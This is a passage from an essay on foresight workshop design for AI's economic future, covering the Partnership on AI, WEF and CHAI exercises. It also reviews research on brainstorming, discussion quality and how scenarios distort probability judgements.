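History can also make people doubt arrangements they take for granted. The case study quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who long regarded trade unions as a nuisance and welcomed their decline, but changed his mind and now wants them involved in decisions about AI. It also discusses what would have happened if unions had remained powerful in the later twentieth century. This is close to backcasting because it treats the present as one of several possible outcomes.

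Lempert and colleagues want history both to free the imagination and to make it more realistic, but these aims can conflict. The weavers' story can lead a group to think that everything about work might change, but also that people who lose one kind of work eventually find another. The lesson participants take probably depends on what they already believe. The organisers noticed that different historical lessons appealed to people from different professions.

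As with visions, it matters what the cases have in common. All three came from industrial economies in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where firms needed workers, most people lived on wages and national governments made the rules. They could help a group question how long an adjustment takes, or how much power a government has over a monopoly. They were much less suited to *The Singularis*, in which people hardly work. The organisers could instead have described people who lived without wages, such as landowners, monks or pensioners, and asked how these people got their status.

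### What the organisers would change

Lempert and colleagues' first recommendation is to let participants create their own scenarios, which might extend the workshop from one day to two. They expect this to bring in more perspectives and give people a greater sense of ownership. It would also deal with the morning's main difficulty, since people are less likely to spend an hour attacking a future they have just invented. But that future might differ less from the present. Two former members of Congress and several financiers would probably not have come up with two robots per person, and without such an unfamiliar scenario, the group might have found it harder to keep a different world in mind.

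Their compromise is for researchers to prepare initial ideas, supported by published analysis, and for participants to adapt them before working backwards. This seems sensible if participants can't remove the assumption the exercise is meant to test. For example, an organiser could let them change everything in *The Singularis* except the ten-hour week.

The organisers also want scenarios with more detail and data, especially about labour markets, the distribution of wealth and the balance of power between countries. Data would have helped with the vision of an economy twenty times larger, because participants could have argued about a growth rate for each decade instead of the total.

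They would also invite a wider range of people, including civil society representatives and ordinary citizens. Finally, they suggest a series of workshops. Participants would propose policies, researchers would examine them, and the results would be discussed at a later meeting. This would make up for the fact that nobody can check in a single day whether a proposed step would have worked.

### Forty-six people and two versions of 2030

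Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought together 46 people in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. They came from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, with about a third from industry. Participants were to work backwards from 2030 to the actions worth starting in 2026.

The organisers prepared two futures, drawing partly on the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which sets out four paths for AI. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) summarises the two futures. In "Slow", AI improves more and more slowly and mostly affects knowledge work. Underemployment, contract work and unstable incomes spread, but the unemployment rate doesn't rise enough to make governments respond. In "Fast", AI and robotics advance more quickly than they do now, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and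 the gains go to people who own assets.

The workshop participants considered two futures, neither of which they were supposed to want, and looked for policies that would improve both. This differs from backcasting as RAND used the word, in which groups started with a future they wanted and looked for a way to reach it. The workshop participants had no description of what success in 2030 would look like.

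Participants started with a list of recommendations that the organisers had drafted with their steering committee. In small groups, some on the United States and others on the rest of the world, they revised the list, added to it and then voted on the most promising proposals. The US groups favoured taxes on wealth from AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance, and more training through community colleges and apprenticeships. They also supported building on Medicare and Social Security to provide services that don't depend on having a job. The international groups favoured open-source models trained on local data, worker protections in government purchasing, a say for workers in how AI is used, and better data on its effects.

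Most of the American proposals enlarge something that already exists, much as Ward's students built on what they already knew. A starter list seems likely to encourage this, and so does voting, because a proposal that one person has just invented has to compete with others that everyone has known for years. Like the World Economic Forum with its futures for jobs, Partnership on AI was looking for "no-regrets" actions. A policy that would prevent a disaster in the fast future but be wasteful in the slow one does badly on this test.

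Participants sometimes had good reason to rely on familiar institutions, however. Partnership on AI reports that participants wanted to expand Medicare and Social Security because the fast future, less than four years away, might not leave enough time to set up new programmes. RAND's groups had less reason to rely on the institutions of 2024, since they had two decades to work with.

The two futures led some people to different answers. Participants in the international discussions tended to see training as most relevant if change was slow, and preferred public investment and social protection if it was fast. Those in the American discussions generally prioritized training in both futures. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes another exercise, in which policymakers discussed a 2030 where growth has nearly doubled and underemployment has risen from 8% to 14%, including among people with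 degrees. They predicted that reskilling wouldn't be enough. They were different people discussing a different scenario, so the figures may not be why they were more pessimistic about training.

Many participants in the July workshop worried that their proposals might not match the disruption of the fast future. Partnership on AI calls this discomfort a finding. It does show that they took the scenario seriously, since they compared their own ideas with it and found them too small. They could not have made that comparison if they had been given only a list of policies.

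But the organisers had partly written the unease into the scenario. Partnership on AI describes "Fast" as a future in which change arrives far faster than tax, safety-net or fiscal systems can adapt, so participants who doubted that better taxes and safety nets would be enough were to some extent repeating the premise. RAND's later crisis games had a similar problem. Predd and colleagues ran 26 two-hour games about economic and social disruption in worlds transformed by AI, and players in nearly every game warned that job losses could come far faster than retraining or unemployment systems could handle. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests, because the same organisation had designed all the crises.

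The Windfall Trust is due to publish expanded versions of the two futures in autumn 2026, though they didn't appear to be out by early October. Partnership on AI plans to publish its recommendations by the end of the year. It says the votes were only a snapshot and that it will test the proposals further, so there is still time for another exercise that starts from the unease. A group could imagine that it is 2030 and Congress has passed everything on the list, but a payroll clerk who finished retraining a year ago still can't pay her rent. The group could then work backwards from her situation to find out what the list left out.

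## Starting broad and narrowing the questions

A group can start right away on a narrow question, such as why a retrained clerk can't pay her rent. Organisers can also start with a broad question, such as what a good economy would look like if AI could do most work, then make each question more specific than the last and have the group build on its earlier answers. About 90 experts worked through such a sequence online in December 2020 as part of the Positive AI Economic Futures project.

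The World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021) presents the results of a project that Charles-Edouard Bouée and Stuart Russell, both from the Forum's Global AI Council, started in April 2020. Russell, a computer scientist, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and CHAI worked with the Forum on the project's workshops.

### A broad premise and six answers

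In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, Russell says the project started from the premise that AI could one day do most of the things people now count as work, including every kind of routine physical or mental labour. This leaves open who owns the machines, who gets the income and what people do all day.

The task seems to have changed during the project. CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* announces a series in which AI specialists, economists and science-fiction authors would help develop policy recommendations for future prosperity. Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of up to $50,000 for one of the workshops, gives the same aim. By December the organisers wanted whole imagined worlds, which they hoped to use in the XPRIZE Foundation's short-film competition. The 2021 report returned to policy, attaching proposals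 to six visions.

The World Economic Forum summary suggests a reason for leaving policy until later. It argues that nobody agrees on which future to aim for, perhaps because people hardly discuss what would be desirable. Someone who has to recommend a tax before anyone has said what it is for will probably recommend one they already liked. That is a fair argument for starting broad, but it remains untested because neither the summary nor Russell's article compares the discussions at the different workshops.

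The broad question divided the participants. Some thought that people freed from traditional work could explore, improve themselves or volunteer, and they usually supported a basic income for everyone. Others considered a basic income an admission of failure, because it assumes most people have nothing of economic value to contribute. They expected people to earn a living from services that only humans can provide, or that customers prefer to get from a human, such as therapy, tutoring and life coaching.

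The Forum's summary concludes that, on either view, education and science need a radical change of direction. But people who agree on this might disagree on a narrower question, such as what a sixteen-year-old studies on Monday morning. Those who hope for a life of exploration would want her to learn how to plan a week in which nobody expects her anywhere, while those who expect a trade in human services would want her to practise sitting with someone who has just lost a husband. A group that discussed only whether schools must change could miss this disagreement.

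Russell had also partly answered the question himself. In an October 2020 article, while the workshops were still running, he compared the future he feared to a cruise ship on which humans are only passengers, and he named full employment among the outcomes to aim for. Anyone who welcomed the end of traditional work would reject that goal. Participants may never have read the article, but an organiser who opens a session with such a comparison narrows the discussion before the first exercise.

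Catenacci (2022), in *Positive AI Economic Futures*, a summary with the same title as the report, lists the main obstacle to each of the six visions and a policy that might help:

| Vision | Main obstacle | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | Human skills lose so much value that a few billionaires own all the important assets | Redistribution |
| Realigned companies | Digital technology concentrates wealth and power | New corporate structures and antitrust rules |
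| Flexible labour markets | The people most likely to lose their jobs are often the least able to take new ones | Retraining later in life, with a better safety net |
| Human-centric AI | The tax system favours automation | Taxes that reward technology which complements workers |
| Fulfilling jobs | AI brings more surveillance and aggressive production targets | Protection for working conditions |
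| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | Some people find a life without work meaningless | A basic income, perhaps with conditions such as education |

Some of these obstacles have little to do with the premise. Catenacci explains that high-level machine intelligence means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. In that world, a fifty-year-old's difficulty with retraining would matter much less than the shortage of jobs to retrain for. Warehouse workers already complain about surveillance and production targets. Only the fears that human skills will lose their value and that life without work will lose its meaning clearly depend on machines that can do nearly everything.

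The report may be describing the decades before such machines arrive, when retraining would still help. A society with machines that can do most work could also choose to leave some of it to people, as in the vision of human-centric AI. But the table looks much like a list of what economists were worried about in 2021. The premise was set in the distant future, but the discussion didn't stay there, probably because almost anything, including a change to next year's tax code, can answer the question "What would a positive future look like?"

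Even the numbers in the visions are hard to dispute when they are this general. Under shared economic prosperity, the world economy is ten times larger because AI has greatly raised productivity, but the Forum's summary gives no date. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes ten times larger in about 78 years (1.03⁷⁸ ≈ 10), so the vision could describe either a revolution or ordinary growth until the end of the century. In a survey the Forum cites, computer scientists gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. Tenfold growth over those 45 years would require about 5.3% a year, a claim specific enough for economists to dispute.

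### Five exercises, from scarcities to one person

Game designer Randy Lubin and a writer at the technology blog Techdirt had two weeks to prepare the December workshop. They had already run Working Futures, in which people met for a day in San Francisco and combined forces from a custom deck of cards into scenarios. Science-fiction writers then turned the scenarios into an anthology of 14 stories. This time everyone would be on Zoom, in breakout rooms that the designers couldn't easily watch, and the scenarios had to describe a positive future.

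The last condition worried them because scenario planning normally follows driving forces wherever they lead, and a group that knows the ending in advance may not discover anything along the way. According to Techdirt, they addressed this by starting with broad ideas about a distant world and narrowing the focus with each exercise. The example of an invented group makes it easier to see how the results of each exercise were used in the next.

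The workshop opened with the question of what would become abundant and what would become scarce as a result. Cars made long-distance travel abundant, and the internet made information abundant but attention scarce. The designers think people find ideas for businesses and jobs in new scarcities. The invented group decides that AI will make tutoring, legal help and medical advice abundant, but that people will lack somebody who knows them well enough to notice that they have stopped coming outside.

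That scarcity suggests what the society should care about, the subject of the next exercise. Groups built a dashboard of qualities the society should optimise, then chose numbers to measure its success. The invented group writes "Everyone has people who would miss them" and measures it by visits per week. Each group then presented its dashboard to another team, which worked out how optimising those qualities could go wrong. In the invented example, the other team objects that a city could sharply increase visits by hiring strangers to knock on doors, without anyone becoming better known.

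The objection gives the group an obstacle for the third exercise, in which it had to tell the story of the last hurdle before the positive future in four newspaper headlines. The designers specified what each had to do: show the hurdle, report a promising development, report resistance to it, and show that society had overcome the hurdle after all. The invented group writes:

- "One in five pensioners in Leeds had no visitor in March"
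- "City to pay residents for calling on their neighbours"
- "Thousands lock their doors against paid visitors"
- "Leeds ends payments, but the visits continue"

If the visits continue without payment, somebody must organise them. This gives the group something to say in the fourth exercise, which asked about the world's essential institutions, participatory organisations and social movements, and whether people there still had jobs. The group invents street associations that keep a visiting rota, along with a movement that defends the right to be left alone.

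In the middle of that exercise, the designers announced a major earthquake. Millions of people were injured, trapped, missing or possibly dead, and much of the infrastructure had stopped working. The groups had to revisit their institutions and work out how they would cope and whether new ones would form. In the invented Leeds, the associations know exactly who lives in each house, which helps the search. But nobody on the rota has done any heavy lifting in years, and the machines that could move the rubble need a network that is down.

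The Forum's Ruth Hickin designed and ran the final exercise, in which each participant received a persona from the future. They considered what this person would think of the world, then discussed in character what they owed society and whether they could find meaning in it. One member of the invented group plays Martin, thirty-four, who survived the earthquake because a neighbour had noticed he was missing. He disliked her visits before the earthquake and still does. The group discusses whether he has to join the rota.

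Martin has brought the group back to the same broad question that divided the project's experts, whether people without traditional work can live well and what others may ask of them. The participants are now discussing it through a specific case, with a street, a rota and a man who wants to stay indoors, so they can no longer settle it by being for or against a basic income.

Starting broad and then narrowing may be the best feature of the design, and it depends more on the choice of the first question than on its breadth. Most economists have a prepared answer to "Should there be a basic income?", but few have one to "What becomes scarce when legal advice is free?" Both questions are broad, but only the unfamiliar one makes an expert think before answering. An organiser who began with the future of work in general could spend the first hour hearing views that the participants had already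 presented elsewhere.

The headlines are the weakest part of the design. The last one had to show success, so a group that thought its hurdle was insurmountable couldn't say so. It could write "Leeds ends payments, but the visits continue" without knowing why the visits would continue. RAND's participants spent much of a morning objecting to gaps of this kind in visions that other people had written. A group that has made up its own successful ending in a few minutes is less likely to object, and the designers had left it only one exercise to work out the institutions before the earthquake.

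The designers also gave every breakout room a slide with an example of what to produce. This was sensible, because people on Zoom can be confused for half an exercise before anyone notices. But the experiments on fixation found that examples encourage people to copy, and every group saw one at each step. An example from another subject, such as the printing press for the exercise on scarcities, would show the format without supplying an answer.

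Techdirt calls the workshop a striking success and reports very enthusiastic feedback. No comparison group of experts discussed the same premise without narrowing the questions, so it's impossible to tell how much the sequence contributed. The ninety participants had agreed to spend a day with economists and novelists, and they might have enjoyed almost any format. The organisers also had the unusual goal of creating imaginative worlds for filmmakers. A world can serve that purpose very well without helping anyone make policy decisions, such as whether to tax data centres.

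### What splitting a question does to a brainstorm

Experiments on brainstorming give better evidence about cause, though on smaller questions. In *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming* (1996), Alan Dennis and colleagues had groups type their ideas into computers. Groups that saw a problem as three smaller problems, one after another, produced about 60% more ideas than groups that saw the whole problem at once. Hamit Coskun and colleagues found a similar effect in *Cognitive Stimulation and Problem Presentation in Idea-Generating Groups* (2000), where people had more ideas when they considered the categories of a problem one at a time than all together.

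This is probably because a group given a whole problem starts on the easiest part and stays there. When the organiser moves everyone to the next part, they have to think about something they would have skipped. In a discussion of life without wages, a group left to itself might spend its time on income. Separate questions about income, status and how people spend their days would lead it to discuss all three.

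But splitting a question into parts is different from narrowing it. In Dennis's experiment, the three parts together covered the original problem, so a group that finished them had considered all of it. In the December workshop, each exercise covered less ground than the one before. Once the invented group had chosen companionship as its scarcity, the remaining exercises didn't require it to mention land, energy or the companies that own the AI. The experiments therefore support asking about several parts of a future in turn, but they don't show that each part should depend on the last.

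Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe tested something closer to narrowing in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* (2014). People brainstormed alone on either a broad or a narrow version of a topic, and those with the narrow version tended to have more original ideas. This sounds backwards, since a broad topic allows more ideas of every kind. An invented example shows how it could happen:

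| | Subjects covered | Ideas per subject | Total ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad question** | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| **Narrow question** | 2 | 15 | 30 |

The first few ideas on any subject are usually the ones that everyone has. Asked how people might live without wages, most experts will quickly suggest a basic income, public services and shares in companies. A group that covers ten subjects can reach thirty ideas by listing the three obvious ones on each. To reach the same total with only two subjects, a group has to think of twelve more ideas on each, so it explores those two in more depth but leaves out the other eight.

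A group can come up with an original idea and still discard it. In an earlier experiment, from 2006, the same three researchers had groups choose the best of the ideas they had just produced. The chosen ideas were no better on average than the rest. In later work they found that people tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. A group narrowing its questions has to choose what to take forward at every step, so a sequence of five exercises gives it several chances to drop an original idea for a more feasible one. The vote at the Partnership on AI workshop carried the same risk.

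Narrow questions are one kind of constraint. In *Creativity and Innovation Under Constraints* (2019), Oguz Acar, Murat Tarakci and Daan van Knippenberg reviewed 145 empirical studies of constraints and concluded that a moderate amount helps. Without constraints, people take the first idea that occurs to them, and with too many they lose motivation or the room to combine ideas. This finding fits the other experiments, but it's hard to use when planning a workshop. The studies cover budgets, deadlines, materials and rules about the product, and nobody can say beforehand whether five exercises and a compulsory happy ending amount to a moderate constraint or a severe one, so an organiser can always blame a bad session on the wrong amount of constraint.

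These experiments also differ greatly from a day of discussion among experts. Most brainstorming research uses students, short sessions and a topic they all know. Researchers count the ideas and have judges rate them, and they usually tell participants not to criticise, which experts discussing 2045 should do. The experts' claims also have to fit together in one account, whereas a brainstorming list can include incompatible ideas.

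### How the first answer shuts out the others

Narrowing at each step reduces the range of futures a group explores. In an idealised sequence of four exercises with five reasonable answers each, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible worlds. A group that picks one answer per exercise considers 20 answers but ends up with one world. Ninety people in groups of six could therefore produce at most 15 of the 625.

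Fifteen worlds might still be a good sample if they were spread out, but the first choice limits that spread far more than the others do. If all 15 groups begin with companionship as the new scarcity, they have ruled out 500 of the 625 worlds before anyone draws a dashboard, however inventive they are later. This is likely to happen when the participants have read the same books, and more likely still when an example slide mentions loneliness. Choosing the axes of a scenario matrix has the same effect, but people can see the axes on the finished diagram. After five exercises, few participants will remember that companionship was only one of several suggestions.

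Each step also gives the group a reason to defend the step before. By the time the invented group meets Martin, it has measured visits, written headlines about them and set up associations to arrange them. If he said he was lonely because his landlord had moved him to a different district, the group's easiest response would be to add him to the visiting rota, because it has no institutions that deal with housing.

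One remedy is for each group to develop two scarcities as far as the dashboard before dropping one. This takes an extra half hour but lets the group compare the two. Another remedy is for the organiser to collect the first answers and give each group a different one to build on, such as companionship, land or the right to make decisions. Groups would lose some of the ownership that comes from choosing, but the workshop as a whole would cover far more. That seems worthwhile if the organiser wants to know what experts have overlooked.

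The sequence can also end with numbers instead of a person. In October 2024, about 30 experts narrowed their discussion this way at Threshold 2030, a conference on the economic effects of AI. *Conference Report Threshold 2030* describes five groups drawing diagrams of causes. One of the quantities they could measure was the median length of a clinical trial in 2030. That length depends partly on how regulators treat drug testing with AI, and it affects how quickly new treatments raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The groups then predicted some of these quantities assuming Scenario 3, a future in which conventional employment declines and basic income or cooperative work might become more common.

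Numerical predictions make disagreement visible in a way that Martin's story can't. If one expert says that trials will take two years and another says seven, they can look for the reason in their diagrams. But asking for numbers shifts the discussion towards things people already measure. For example, statistics offices will publish productivity figures in 2030, but not how many people in Leeds would be missed. The predictions were also conditional on the scenario, so a prediction about trials under Scenario 3 will be impossible to score if 2030 looks nothing like that scenario.

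The two endings suit different kinds of uncertainty. Experts who agree on what they want but disagree about what AI will do to an industry should probably finish with numbers. The Forum's participants disagreed about what makes a life good, so a forecast of clinical trials would not have changed their minds.

### A rival team and an earthquake

Both interruptions in the December workshop made groups revisit finished work, but at different depths. The rival team, which examined a dashboard for harmful side effects, could show that counting visits would lead to unwanted visitors, and the obvious response was to find a better measure. The team was not asked whether companionship was the wrong thing to care about. To raise that question, the organiser would have to hand over the list of scarcities along with the dashboard and ask what the group had left out.

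Criticism also works better when it is sincere. In experiments from 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group with people told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better thinking from the others. A rival team is somewhere in between, because it is told to criticise but may find that it believes its criticism. An organiser could make sincere criticism more likely by pairing groups that really disagree. In the Forum's project, people who thought a basic income was an admission of failure could have critiqued a dashboard by people who welcomed the end of work.

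The earthquake makes the group revisit an earlier step than the critique does, because it removes the abundances. In every later exercise, the group assumed that AI would supply advice, goods and labour. When the network goes down, the group finds out which of its institutions depended on that supply and which people still have practical skills. It might decide that practical skill, rather than company, was the scarce thing in its world all along, which would change its answer to the first question.

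Still, experts know what happens after a disaster such as an earthquake, so a group may simply describe rescue teams and field hospitals and attach its new institutions to them. An earthquake also comes from outside society, so nobody in the invented world has to be at fault. Asking what happens if the company that runs the AI triples its prices would test who has power in that world, and every group would have to say who owns the machines. An organiser should choose a shock that raises a subject the groups have avoided.

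Timing also matters, because an earthquake in the first exercise would have had nothing to damage, and one after the personas would have come too late for anyone to rebuild. The December groups faced the earthquake when they had institutions to test but hadn't yet taken on personas, so they could change their world without discarding much.

### What counts as a better discussion

Organisers usually report that a discussion was good without saying how. A discussion can be good because it covers many subjects, explores one in depth, includes reasons for its claims, has participants respond to one another, or produces something useful. Narrowing the questions should help with some of these and harm others. The invented group covered very little, followed its subject from a scarcity to a particular man, and finished without a policy. Whether it did well depends on which of these qualities the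 organiser wanted.

Researchers have mostly measured participants' own opinions. In *Exploring the Relationship between Scenario Planning and Perceptions of Strategic Conversation Quality* (2007), Thomas Chermack, Louis van der Merwe and Susan Lynham had people in an organisation rate the quality of its conversations before and after a scenario project, and reported an improvement. Chermack and other colleagues later used before-and-after surveys to study participants' decision-making styles and mental models.

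A rating before the project makes these surveys more useful than the usual feedback form because it shows whether anything changed, though not why. Colleagues who spend several days talking about strategy will probably think better of their conversations whatever method they use. They also learn during the project what its organisers regard as good conversation, so they may rate themselves by a different standard at the end. And people can enjoy a discussion that covers only familiar ideas. Wack's managers at Shell, for example, would presumably have rated a pleasant discussion highly even if everyone in it had assumed that oil supply would keep up with demand.

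Political scientists judge discussions from the transcript instead. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced the Discourse Quality Index in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) and designed it for parliamentary debates. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people in a good discussion justify their claims and can change their minds when they hear a better argument. A coder finds each speech that makes a demand, a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen, and scores it on several scales. One runs from 0 to 3 for how well the speaker justifies the demand. Applied to an invented remark about Leeds, it would work roughly like this:

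- 0: "The city should tax computing power."
- 1: "The city should tax computing power. People here are poor." The speaker gives a reason but doesn't connect it to the tax.
- 2: "The city should tax computing power, because people here have no wages and the tax would give them an income."
- 3: The speaker adds a second complete reason, for instance that a tax would slow the growth of data centres that are using up the city's water.

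Other scales record whether the speaker appeals to the common good or to the interests of one group, whether they treat other groups and opposing arguments with respect, and whether they offer a compromise. Coders also note whether somebody interrupts the speaker. Two people can code the same transcript separately and compare their scores, so the result depends much less on whether people enjoyed the day.

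Narrowing the question should raise the score for justification, because it's easier to give two complete reasons for or against putting Martin on a rota than for or against "a positive future". Anyone who objects also has a specific claim to answer. This is a prediction based on how the index works, as the December workshop's organisers didn't publish transcripts or scores that could test it.

The index wouldn't measure most of what a foresight exercise is for, though. It scores demands, and much of the useful talk about a future contains none. For example, pointing out that the associations know who lives in each house improves the earthquake exercise without proposing anything. Role-play causes another problem, because a participant who argues well as Martin may not believe the argument. Most importantly, the index has no scale for range or novelty. A group of labour economists could get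 top marks for debating a job guarantee for 2045 with excellent reasons, respect and a thoughtful compromise, even though this is the kind of discussion the organiser hoped to prevent.

So an organiser would have to measure range separately. The December workshop suited this because each group recorded its answers on its own slides. Raters could count how many different institutions a group proposed, how many had no close equivalent today, and how many of the ideas in the last exercise came from the first. The slides would also show how often groups copied the example. A recording would be better, because slides miss ideas that people mentioned but didn't type, but slides are easy to collect and every workshop of this kind produces them.

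The earthquake would be the easiest part to test. Half the groups, chosen at random, would get it in the middle of the fourth exercise, while the others would spend the same time adding detail to their institutions. Raters would then see only the final slides, with any mention of an earthquake removed, and judge which worlds had changed more since the first exercise and which contained institutions that nobody had thought of before. With seven or eight groups in each half, the test would detect only a large effect.

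## How scenarios change judgements of probability

Raters can judge how inventive a group's imagined world is without considering how likely it is, but the people who built that world may find it harder to separate the two. A group that has spent a day imagining Leeds with street associations and a visiting rota could easily go home thinking such associations are more likely than it thought that morning, even though it has learned nothing new about Leeds.

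### Five likely steps

Every detail in a story is one more thing that has to come true. Dilys Pugh's allowance in Swansea depends on at least five steps: companies build data centres nearby, they need the water board's agreement, the board gets shares in return, the shares become valuable, and the board divides the income among households. Suppose each step has an 80% chance and the steps are independent. The chance that all five happen is:

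0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

An expert can therefore find every step likely and still reasonably judge the whole story unlikely. In practice, the steps are seldom independent. For example, companies that badly need the board's agreement are more likely to hand over shares. The right figure for each step is its probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Using those figures may bring the probability of the whole story above 33%, but adding a sixth step can never raise it.

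The outcome is more likely than the story, because there are other ways to reach it. People in Swansea could also live on income from AI if the city taxed computing power, as Leeds does, or if a national fund owned the data centres. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of these routes works when the water board's route fails. The chance that people in Swansea live on income from AI is then:

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30 ≈ 0.53

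So a reader can believe too firmly in the water board and also underrate the outcome because they know of only one way it could happen. In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman made the related point that people who judge probability by working through scenarios tend to rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, as more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

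### Forecasters in Istanbul

Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of detail on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations.

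The invasion and the suspension can't be more likely together than the suspension alone. But the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The congress participants also rated a 30% fall in American oil consumption as more likely together with a dramatic rise in the oil price (0.36%) than alone (0.22%). Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

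Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. This makes the result more relevant to foresight exercises, where people usually read the story without judging the claim on its own. In other problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that people with statistical training did better than novices only when the comparison was very obvious.

Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are to happen, and that the easier judgement raises their estimate for the harder one. Mentioning a cause tended to raise estimates when the cause explained the event reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself and wouldn't have occurred to people without a prompt. For example, students thought it more likely that a smuggler had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than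 that he had killed an employee for any reason.

The water board's shares have the same three qualities, or would if the writer explained the deal better. Explaining the mechanism carefully therefore gives experts something they can examine, but also makes the story easier to overrate.

Some psychologists object that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, so someone who takes it to mean something like "plausible" could rank the fuller story higher without misjudging its probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out with a bet that didn't use the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up when the experimenters rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was identical to another except for an extra green roll at the start, so it was less likely. But 65% of those who played for real money chose the longer one, apparently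 because it looked more typical of a mostly green die. Misunderstanding the word can't explain that, though it may still explain part of the result in Istanbul.

### Imagining the winner

A story may make an event seem more likely even without a convincing cause. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

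In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. In both experiments, asking some students to also explain the event they imagined made no difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once people can picture it easily.

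The football result suggests that the effect depends on how people arrive at their answers. People can judge whether a team will get a coveted invitation from a general impression, whereas predicting its record may make them think about the games it has to play. Most questions about society in 2045 seem more like the question about the invitation. But Carroll's students had little at stake, and neither experiment shows how long the effect lasted.

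### Wider ranges and firmer opinions

If one scenario makes a future seem too likely, using several might offset this effect. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. According to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, his MBA students chose strategic issues, forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. They widened the ranges after using scenarios. The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just from considering the same question again. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow.

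Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, seem to have found the opposite. They divided 186 people into groups that read no scenario, one or two, then asked them for forecasts covering the next fifty years. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the topics included the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

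Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference may have arisen because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and because Schoemaker's students probably knew more about their topics. Another possible reason is that the two experiments measured different things. Suppose someone predicts that the world will have between 9 and 11 billion people in 2075 and rates her confidence at five out of ten. After reading two scenarios, she changes the range to between 8 and 12 billion and her confidence to seven. Her wider range shows more uncertainty, but she trusts her forecast more, perhaps because she now has reasons for both ends of the range.

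Kuhn and Sniezek designed their experiment to separate confidence from uncertainty, and they report that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty. An organiser who only asks "How confident are you?" could therefore miss a useful change in the ranges people give, or mistake feeling better informed for knowing more.

### Canada at 158%

The best-known evidence that scenarios distort experts' judgement comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts from experts for almost twenty years. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes generally forecast better.

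Tetlock also gave some of his experts scenario exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and on the Japanese economy. In the Canadian exercise, which Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 1, as they should. They then considered more specific branches, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness. Their probabilities for all the branches added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09.

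Organisers can scale such numbers down until they add up to 100%, but the results are still distorted. In an invented example, an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it holds together. After she considers several vivid ways for it to break up, her probabilities for those branches add up to 78%. The branches in which it holds together still add up to 80%, so the total is 158%. After scaling, the chance of a break-up is 78 ÷ 158, or about 49%. This is more than double her original estimate, mainly because she had more stories about provinces leaving than about provinces staying.

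Something similar seems to have happened to Tetlock's foxes. Collins reports that their forecasts, once adjusted, were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. According to *Mind Wide Open*, experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities. This is discouraging for organisers of foresight exercises, who would normally want to invite open-minded specialists.

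The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against the method than the probabilities that added up to 158%, which are wrong whatever happens. Canada didn't break up, so any method that made people take a break-up more seriously was bound to make their forecasts less accurate. The same method might have improved accuracy if Tetlock had tested it on a country that did break up.

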